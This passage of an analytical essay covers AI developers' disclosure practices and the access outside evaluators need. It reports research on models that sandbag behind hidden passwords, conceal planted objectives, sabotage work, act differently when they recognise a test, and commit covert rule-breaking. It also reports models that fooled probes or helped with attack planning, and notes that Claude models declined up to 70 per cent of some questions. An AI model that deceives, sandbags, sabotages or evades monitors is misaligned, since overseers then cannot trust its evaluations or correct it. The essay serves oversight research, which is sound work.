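Finally, the model assumes that people who notice a company's silence will punish it. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails loses nothing if the same chatbot helps a stranger attack a hospital. Businesses that build products on an AI model take on more of its risk, and Wan and colleagues suggest this is one reason developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. Regulators and people suing the company can also see what it discloses, so it might withhold a result that its customers would have forgiven.

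### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' Index is the most systematic measure of what companies disclose. The 2025 edition is the third and was still current in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. The researchers contacted 23 developers. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, from public material. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

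IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a fall in transparency, but the years are not directly comparable. For 2025, the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Google's by six, which harder indicators could easily explain.

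Some companies became more secretive between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of its training chips in 2024 but only the type in 2025, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

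Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects on society. The table shows the percentage of indicators that companies satisfied in six areas.

| Area | Average of 13 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Computing power | 26 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Usage data | 25 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
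| Risks | 32 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 37 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 57 | 43 | 29 | 71 |

The total scores are therefore a poor guide to openness about safety. Disclosing water consumption counts for as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI score much higher on risks and safeguards than on the inputs to their models, which fits the trade-secret explanation. Still, only four of the 13 developers tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The scores also partly reflect effort, since a company that writes its own report can add facts the researchers could not have found.

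IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, and Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that transparency depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, but it may understate how much a frontier company could lose by doing the same. IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, and a company that spends far more on a model has more to lose by explaining how it made it. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

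### Sharing between companies

Some information that is too sensitive to publish could still go to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry set up in 2023, exists partly for this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability, including models' ability to act autonomously. The author could not tell from public material how binding the agreement is, and it does not appear to cover methods for fixing these problems.

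Those methods may be what companies least want to share, because a safer model is often a more useful product. The essay describes interviews about self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who found that people in the industry saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. Participants also worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data would reveal how its systems worked. If AI companies behave the same way, several teams will solve the same problem separately, and one company may release a model that a rival's unpublished method would have made safer.

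Competition law is another obstacle to sharing information, though companies can exaggerate it. The law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and exchanging prices or release plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing warnings about a vulnerability is much less risky. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among companies to delay releasing their models would be riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

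Even if companies shared safety information well with each other, outsiders would learn little from it. A company could warn its competitors about a new kind of attack while hiding an embarrassing test result from the public, and its competitors might have similar results they would rather not discuss.

### How long the secrets last

Shlegeris thinks companies have little "secret sauce." A broader objection is that trade secrets are a weak excuse for withholding information if anyone can download a comparable model a few months later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can handle, and cites an average lag of about four months on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

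However, a rival can match a model's abilities without knowing how its developer trained it, especially through distillation. Open-weight releases do not fill in the missing details either. Mozilla looked at 16 notable ones and found that none included the full data recipe. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which developed three of the most influential open models, all scored below average on the Transparency Index. An evaluator could not learn from any of this whether Anthropic or OpenAI had applied training pressure to a model's reasoning. A four-month lead may also be very valuable to a company whose models are speeding up its own research.

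The short lag is a better argument for putting a time limit on secrecy than for ending it. Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, which lowers the score at which companies are willing to disclose. In the worked example, a fall in the cost from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the share of companies that stay silent from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. A frontier company could publish how it trained a model's reasoning once open-weight models had caught up with that model. Researchers could use the information, and critics could check it against what the company had said at the time. The information would come too late for anyone deciding whether the company should release the model, so someone outside the company would have to see the details while they were still secret.

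## What access outside researchers say they need

Letting outsiders work with a secret model under controlled conditions is usually called structured access. In 2022 Toby Shevlane defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should stop users from doing harm with the system, deliberately or not, and from altering or copying it to get round the restrictions. A simple example is an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send queries to a model and receive answers without giving customers access to its weights.

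Companies built their APIs for customers, though, and researchers often need other kinds of access. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to identify which kinds.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager began with 66 AI safety papers published since 2020. The papers either came from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or cited work that did. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and in 26 of those they studied a model their own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers used an in-house model. Ten of the others used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture.

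Researchers' choice of topic also depended on how they could access a model. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, because that work usually involves retraining a model or looking inside it. Five of the six papers that did were evaluations, which mostly require only asking a model questions and reading its answers.

Published papers show only the research that people managed to do, so Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Six worked at universities, four at AI companies, and two were academics on leave at companies. Seven, all based mainly in academia, said access helped decide which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples, changes a model's behaviour, and couldn't do the project without being able to fine-tune. Another wanted to know how models keep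 track of variables, as when a user says that X stands for sunflowers and then talks about X. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models that the researcher could look inside struggled with it, so there was little point in studying how they did it.

Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they could use. One said that a company might swap the model behind an API halfway through a study without telling anyone. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the company had not trained it that way.

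They recommended that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers, with these features:

- facts about each model's size, training and data
- the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, and control over how it chooses among them
- old versions that stay available after a new release
- fine-tuning
- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Some interviewees did not want deep access. Evaluators said they could learn a lot from inputs and outputs alone, though running enough queries was expensive. Interpretability researchers wanted nearly everything, yet one of them was fairly confident that no interpretability method could yet support firm claims about safety. That admission makes the interviews more believable, because the people asking for more access had a reason to exaggerate what they would do with it. Still, 12 people is a small sample,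 and researchers lose nothing by asking for more access.

Some of the complaints are out of date. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so researchers who want to study how models handle variables have plenty of models to use. But the lack of information is still a problem, even with open-weight models.

### Three access levels

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release have more specific needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that people often group together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, drawing on public evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Each level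 includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
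| Training data | Topics and sources left out, dangerous topics left in, subjects covered in safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown, and how the company selected the data |
| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software around the model |
| Company's own tests | Statements about what they found | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
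| Safeguards | A list, their design and measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Gradients show how a small change inside the model would change its output, which helps an evaluator search for weaknesses far faster than guessing. AL1 counts as black-box, but it is much better access than a customer gets. For example, it includes the chain of thought, which other schemes treat as grey-box.

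More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, seeing a model's word probabilities helps evaluators who have a short deadline. But some kinds of access have no substitute. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are very hard to find by sending queries, even for someone who has all the training data. A large set of documents is also of little use to evaluators who have only a week to read it.

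Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators have too little time at AL1 to design their own tests and more time at AL2, but they allot 20 working days to both. In practice, the main difference between AL1 and AL2 is what the evaluator can do with the model.

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code allows three standards for this, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each:

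- AL1 is "best practice", the least they think the Code accepts. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is "the state of the art", for models with much greater abilities than their predecessors.
- AL3 is "more innovative", for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

They concede that other readers could interpret the Code differently.

They also think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements, can probably handle any that remain. Companies have granted parts of AL2 before. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers how their filters score requests. But these grants went to different people in different years, and a company may find it harder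 to provide all of AL2 together. Many evaluators have not even had AL1. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues found no outside white-box test of a closed model, and no company that had given evaluators more than 20 working days. But they could check only public information. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant deeper access under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, so some evaluators may have had more access than is publicly known.

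### One test at each level

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model could break into a company's network by giving it 50 practice break-ins (an invented number).

An evaluator with no early access has to use the released product. If the model refuses all 50 tasks in a test, the evaluator learns that the model's safeguards blocked those prompts, but not whether the model could have done the tasks.

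At AL1, the evaluator can use the helpful-only version with the filters off, so refusals should no longer hide what the model can do. The model succeeds at 8 of the 50 tasks. Its chain of thought shows that several attempts failed because a tool crashed. After the evaluator repairs the tool, the score rises to 12, or 24 per cent. If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of such break-ins, the true rate is probably between 14 and 37 per cent. The evaluator can report that the model does at least this well with these prompts and tools, but a more skilled attacker might get better results.

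At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on worked solutions to other break-ins. If the model then succeeds at 25 of the 50, it is probably more dangerous than the earlier prompts showed. The training might have taught the model something new, but a small amount of training more likely brought out an ability it already had.

Word probabilities can reveal rare successes as well as rare lapses in refusal. Suppose a break-in depends on a single command, and the model has a 3 per cent chance of giving the right one. An evaluator who tries ten times will probably see only failures, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95). Few real tasks depend on one command, so the estimate is rarely this simple.

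At AL3, the evaluator can check whether the score reflects the model's ability. A search of the training data might show that it contained some of the 25 solutions, which would make the score too high. The model's activations might suggest that it recognised the test and deliberately did badly (sandbagging), which would make the score too low. The company's own transcripts might show that its staff got the model through 35 break-ins with better tools. If none of these checks turns up a problem, the evaluator can say with some confidence that 25 is close to the model's limit. Researchers have tried such checks on open-weight models, which they can study without a company's permission.

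### Confidence in the result

Even an evaluator with AL3 access can reach a wrong conclusion if the company hands over the wrong model. It might supply an earlier, weaker checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose, and sound tests of that checkpoint would not apply to the model customers get.

Brundage and colleagues address this problem with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions, whereas access levels describe what an evaluator can use. At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

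Despite their similar names, the two scales start at different levels. AL1 is meant as a minimum, whereas AAL-1 is the best that outside assessments of AI achieve today. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot projects to change that. They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change, since a company can alter a model or the software around it within days.

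The proposals for deeper access come largely from people who would use it. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, but none from a frontier company. Bucknall, Trager and two of Charnock's co-authors also worked on the Brundage paper, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among separate groups would. Their technical arguments may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for evidence from people who stand to lose from deeper access.

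### The security risks

Companies had more of a say in a task force run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier companies joined evaluators and cybersecurity specialists in three online workshops between October and December 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the resulting report, draws on 39 experts. Despite the companies' involvement, the first recommendation in its online summary is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation".

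Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate how much each type of access would help someone cause various kinds of damage. "High" means the access is a main way to cause the damage, which would be much harder without it. The table shows some of their ratings, and a dash means they saw no relevant risk.

| Type of access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
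|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' judgement that AL2, which includes fine-tuning, carries little security risk. But the risk depends heavily on how the company arranges access. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy and the company deletes it afterwards, a backdoor in that copy never reaches a customer. Someone could still misuse the copy before then, or keep access to it for longer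 than agreed, so the company has to control who can use it and when.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples do not involve evaluators. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after the company gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The leak is a strong argument against sending out copies of the weights, but a weak one against letting evaluators study them on the company's own machines.

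Some of the most widespread risks are ordinary, such as stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluator has finished. Companies already know how to deal with these by requiring a second proof of identity at login, giving each evaluator only the permissions a test needs, and setting accounts to expire. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to train their staff in security and store transcripts safely. Hurel and colleagues do not try to settle how much access is enough.

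### Deep access without releasing the weights

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) review ways for an evaluator to study a model's internals without taking a copy. "GPAI" is the EU's abbreviation for general-purpose AI.

A company can offer a remote interface that gives evaluators more access than an ordinary API. The evaluator sends a small program, which runs next to the model on the company's servers and returns only the results, such as whether a detector found signs of deception in the activations. This protects the weights from direct copying, but the company has to build and maintain the interface, and the results can still reveal information about the model. Researchers have worked out parts of a commercial model's design from the word probabilities its API returned. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought researchers could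 map some of a model's inner workings without seeing the actual numbers, but another thought this would necessarily reveal a lot about its architecture.

Limiting how fast data can leave the server makes a model's weights harder to steal. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days, far longer than a typical evaluation. The same limit does little to protect a secret that fits on one page, such as a new training method. It also slows down honest evaluators who need a lot of data.

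A company keeps the most control when outside researchers work on its premises. Staff can screen visitors, accompany them, and show them documents in a reading room from which nothing may be removed. Tlaie and Farrell consider this the best option for security, but think compulsory inspections across borders are unrealistic for now because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Voluntary visits are already possible, but they take up staff time, and only a few evaluators can be there at once. Visitors who later work with a rival may also unintentionally pass on something they remember, a risk that only a confidentiality agreement can address.

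An isolated machine has no connection to the internet or the rest of the company's network. This contains accidents and makes it much harder to send anything out. Evaluators can use the machine on site or, through a single guarded connection, from elsewhere. But they cannot use their normal online tools, and they may have to build a replica of any website or service that a test requires.

All these methods leave the company in charge of the hardware, so it could look at the evaluator's test questions and train its next model to pass them. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that shields the code and data inside even from the machine's operator. The company could load its weights into the enclave and the evaluator its questions, and neither would see the other's material. Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the most promising way to keep both sides' material private,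 but in March 2025 nobody knew whether it would work for models with billions of weights. Highly skilled attackers may also be able to infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Charnock and colleagues add that, for now, everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

Encryption could in theory do the same job without special hardware, by letting an evaluator test a model while its weights stay encrypted. Tlaie and Farrell say this method is far from ready for modern language models.

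Logging is much simpler. The system records who connected, which files they opened and what they ran. Logging cannot prevent theft, but it discourages it and helps investigators afterwards. It also shows the company what the evaluator tested, which some evaluators may prefer to keep private. The log can help the evaluator too if it includes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The evaluator could then tell whether the company had supplied a different checkpoint from the one customers use, but only by also getting the fingerprint of the customers' model, which runs on the company's own servers.

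## Experiments on what deeper access reveals

Researchers have begun to test whether deeper access changes what an evaluator finds. They plant a problem in a model, give people or AI agents different tools, and count how many find it. So far, the evidence that fine-tuning helps is stronger than the evidence that reading a model's internals does.

### The claims made in 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access was not enough, companies had, as far as the public knew, given outside auditors little else. The paper makes four main claims for deeper access:

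- Gradients let an evaluator calculate which prompts will make a model fail, including strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to try.
- Activations can show what a model knows even when its answers do not.
- Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training has hidden without removing.
- A company's records help evaluators trace a fault to its cause and aim their tests at whatever the company has not checked.

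These claims rested mostly on earlier research into individual techniques, not on comparisons between auditors with different access. Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research. Later experiments have tested the claims about activations and fine-tuning directly, and the claim about records in part. Gradients differ because outsiders can sometimes use an open model's gradients instead. Researchers had already bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with an attack calculated on an open model.

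### Searching for planted goals

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model an objective related to reward hacking, then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams found it.

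Four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore replayed the game with AI agents, which start fresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to stick with their first idea. When another program ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search of the training data, neither of which an outsider with black-box access would have. This is good evidence for Casper and colleagues' view, but Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on a new one.

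Two later experiments point the other way. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. A second AI model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. White-box tools consistently improved its guesses, but a black-box trick called prefilling did better. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the secret-keeping model's answer, such as "My secret is", and the model continues.

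In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four copies of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, producing 56 models. The behaviours included constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. For each behaviour, two copies learned from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every copy not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

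An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times per model, for a total of 896 attempts with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's next message, or continuing plain text, with the agent choosing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
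| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The white-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Against the stronger concealment training, agents with white-box tools did slightly worse than agents with none. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with the milder training.

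The white-box tools often found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into features that people can name. In the model that faked coding solutions, it found features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Artificially "honest" models also reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence.

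AuditBench also had no tool for searching the training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's replay. Its results are therefore evidence against the interpretability tools of early 2026, but they provide little evidence about outside-the-box access.

The experiments also do not show that an ordinary customer has enough access. Many chatbots and APIs do not let users write the start of the model's answer, have the model generate the user's side of a conversation, or switch off the chat format. Cywiński and colleagues call some of these features non-standard. A company could offer them to evaluators without exposing its weights, and this evidence suggests that doing so would be an easy improvement.

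### Finding models that hide their abilities

Fine-tuning did better in a game about sandbagging, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Staff from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI organised the game. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly unless the input contained a hidden password, and three were harmless. The red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages, to mislead investigators.

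One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its "password" was a two-space indent in the list of tools, which made it do its best. It did badly when the indent was the usual four spaces.

The investigators, called the blue team, first spent 160 person-hours on the models without permission to train them. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only one model correctly, while guessing at random would have averaged two and a half. They suspected all three harmless models and declared only Cedar fit to release.

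The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. A single worked example of a test question made Cedar's scores jump, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. They now had two models right, though Maple only just, since they put their suspicion of it at 49 per cent and the rules allowed at most 50 for a harmless model. They also became less suspicious of Oak, which they had correctly identified before.

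Two out of five is still a poor result, partly because the blue team was short of time. It never trained Oak on the hacking challenges, and it didn't train Yew, a harmless model, at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have exposed Oak and reduced the suspicion of Yew. Training can also improve an honest model, so fine-tuning is more reliable for finding out what a model can do than whether it was hiding that ability. What the model can do usually matters more in a test of dangerous abilities, which supports Charnock and colleagues' decision to include fine-tuning in their middle access level.

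The evidence on probes is harder to interpret. They correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, and would have improved the blue team's answers in the first round. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. An evaluator with full white-box access could still be unable to tell real warnings from false ones.

### Planted problems and real ones

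Researchers plant problems because they need to know the right answer to score the auditors. But a planted problem may be easier to find than a real one. Brief training on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may leave more diffuse ones. This would make white-box tools in particular look more effective than they are.

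A planted problem can also be harder to find than a real one. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about it in their chains of thought. A model that sandbagged without such training might write out its plan, where an evaluator could read it. But it might instead be harder to catch, because it could adapt to the evaluator's methods, which none of Taylor's models did. Nobody knows which planted problems most resemble the real ones that will matter.

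*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he judged all five correctly.

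The automated auditor's summary and scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but it was lost when the auditor averaged over thousands of them. One model had written in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Someone with the transcripts caught the other two saboteurs in an afternoon, but an outsider who received only the summary, which is roughly what a system card provides, would have missed them.

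The test was fairly easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some unrelated coding tasks, which gave Bowman more to find. But an outsider would have found the test harder than Bowman did. The models mostly sabotaged tasks that looked like Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues say that telling the models apart should be difficult without data of that kind. Knowing how a company uses its model may therefore help an evaluator as much as seeing inside the model.

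### When a model recognises a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists one advantage of black-box audits as showing how a system behaves in practice. This is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which is less certain when a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it believes are real, but in only 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and never mistakes a real task for one. (All these numbers are invented.) An evaluator will then measure

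0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%,

although the rate in real use is 10 per cent. Running more tests does not help. It gives the evaluator a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Recognising a test may or may not change what a model does, so researchers have to measure the effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured it in OpenAI's o3 model by editing its chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions (rule-breaking that the model concealed) rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

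Another approach is to make tests harder for models to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had an automated auditor build its tests from real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The auditor relied on this material, which companies seldom give outsiders. The tests' realism score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The models may not have been adjusting this behaviour for tests, or the improved tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

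### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that evaluation awareness has made white-box access necessary. Evaluators can look for awareness in a model's chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In a study of Mythos Preview, Anthropic put unwritten awareness at 6.5 per cent and written awareness at 0.8 per cent. Using another method, which translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases where the model had written nothing about it.

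In the invented example, the model might write down its suspicion in only a tenth of the tests it recognises. If so, an evaluator who reads the chain of thought and discards that tenth will raise the estimate only from 3.6 to 3.7 per cent. An evaluator who could reliably detect awareness in the activations could discard all the recognised tests and get much closer to 10 per cent.

Apollo asks for several things:

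- the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- the model's activations
- use of any control the company has built to make a model less aware that it is in a test
- the same access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary.

Anthropic has built a control of this kind. When it suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An outside evaluator who tests the same model without the control may well get a more reassuring result than Anthropic's staff.

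Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it says it works with all the frontier companies on tests before release, so it would be one of the main users of the access it requests. The evidence is also more mixed than its argument suggests. The o3 experiment, which measures the effect on behaviour most directly, needed only permission to edit the model's written reasoning. The results that did require activations came from Anthropic, and there is no independent record of what a model actually noticed to check them against. Suppressing activations could also cause some misbehaviour by itself, much as the artificially honest models in AuditBench reported faults they did not have.

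Apollo Research adds that signals in a model's activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in its answers. That may be true, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers can also train a model to evade white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues also fooled probes using only double negatives.

The demand for equal access is the strongest of the four because it does not depend on white-box methods being reliable. If a company bases a safety claim on a method, an outside evaluator needs that method to check the claim, even if the check shows that the method is poor. The company also already has the method, and evaluators could use it remotely.

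### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results on August 27. Few outside evaluators were probably better qualified, but neither company gave the other much access. They tested the models through the public APIs, with some of the safety filters around the models relaxed.

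*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In simulated conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and building spyware, often after a simple, direct request. Claude Opus 4 gave some of the same help but resisted more. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, and several encouraged users who seemed delusional, after some initial resistance. Anthropic found none of the models severely misaligned, and rated o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better.

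OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but they were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time on questions meant to provoke invented facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests for it.

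The companies did not have equal access to the reasoning of each other's models. Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, while OpenAI could read and quote reasoning from Claude. In one case, Opus 4 identified an attempt to trick it into revealing a password, reasoned that it should not fall for the trick, and then printed the password anyway. A tester who saw only the answer would probably have concluded that the model had not noticed the attack, which would suggest a different fix.

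Unfamiliarity with the other company's models also distorted some results. Anthropic ran many of its tests through software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. In a test of secret sabotage, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this difference to their set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps, rather than to OpenAI's models being safer. OpenAI's engineers might have helped correct this problem without giving anyone access to the models' weights.

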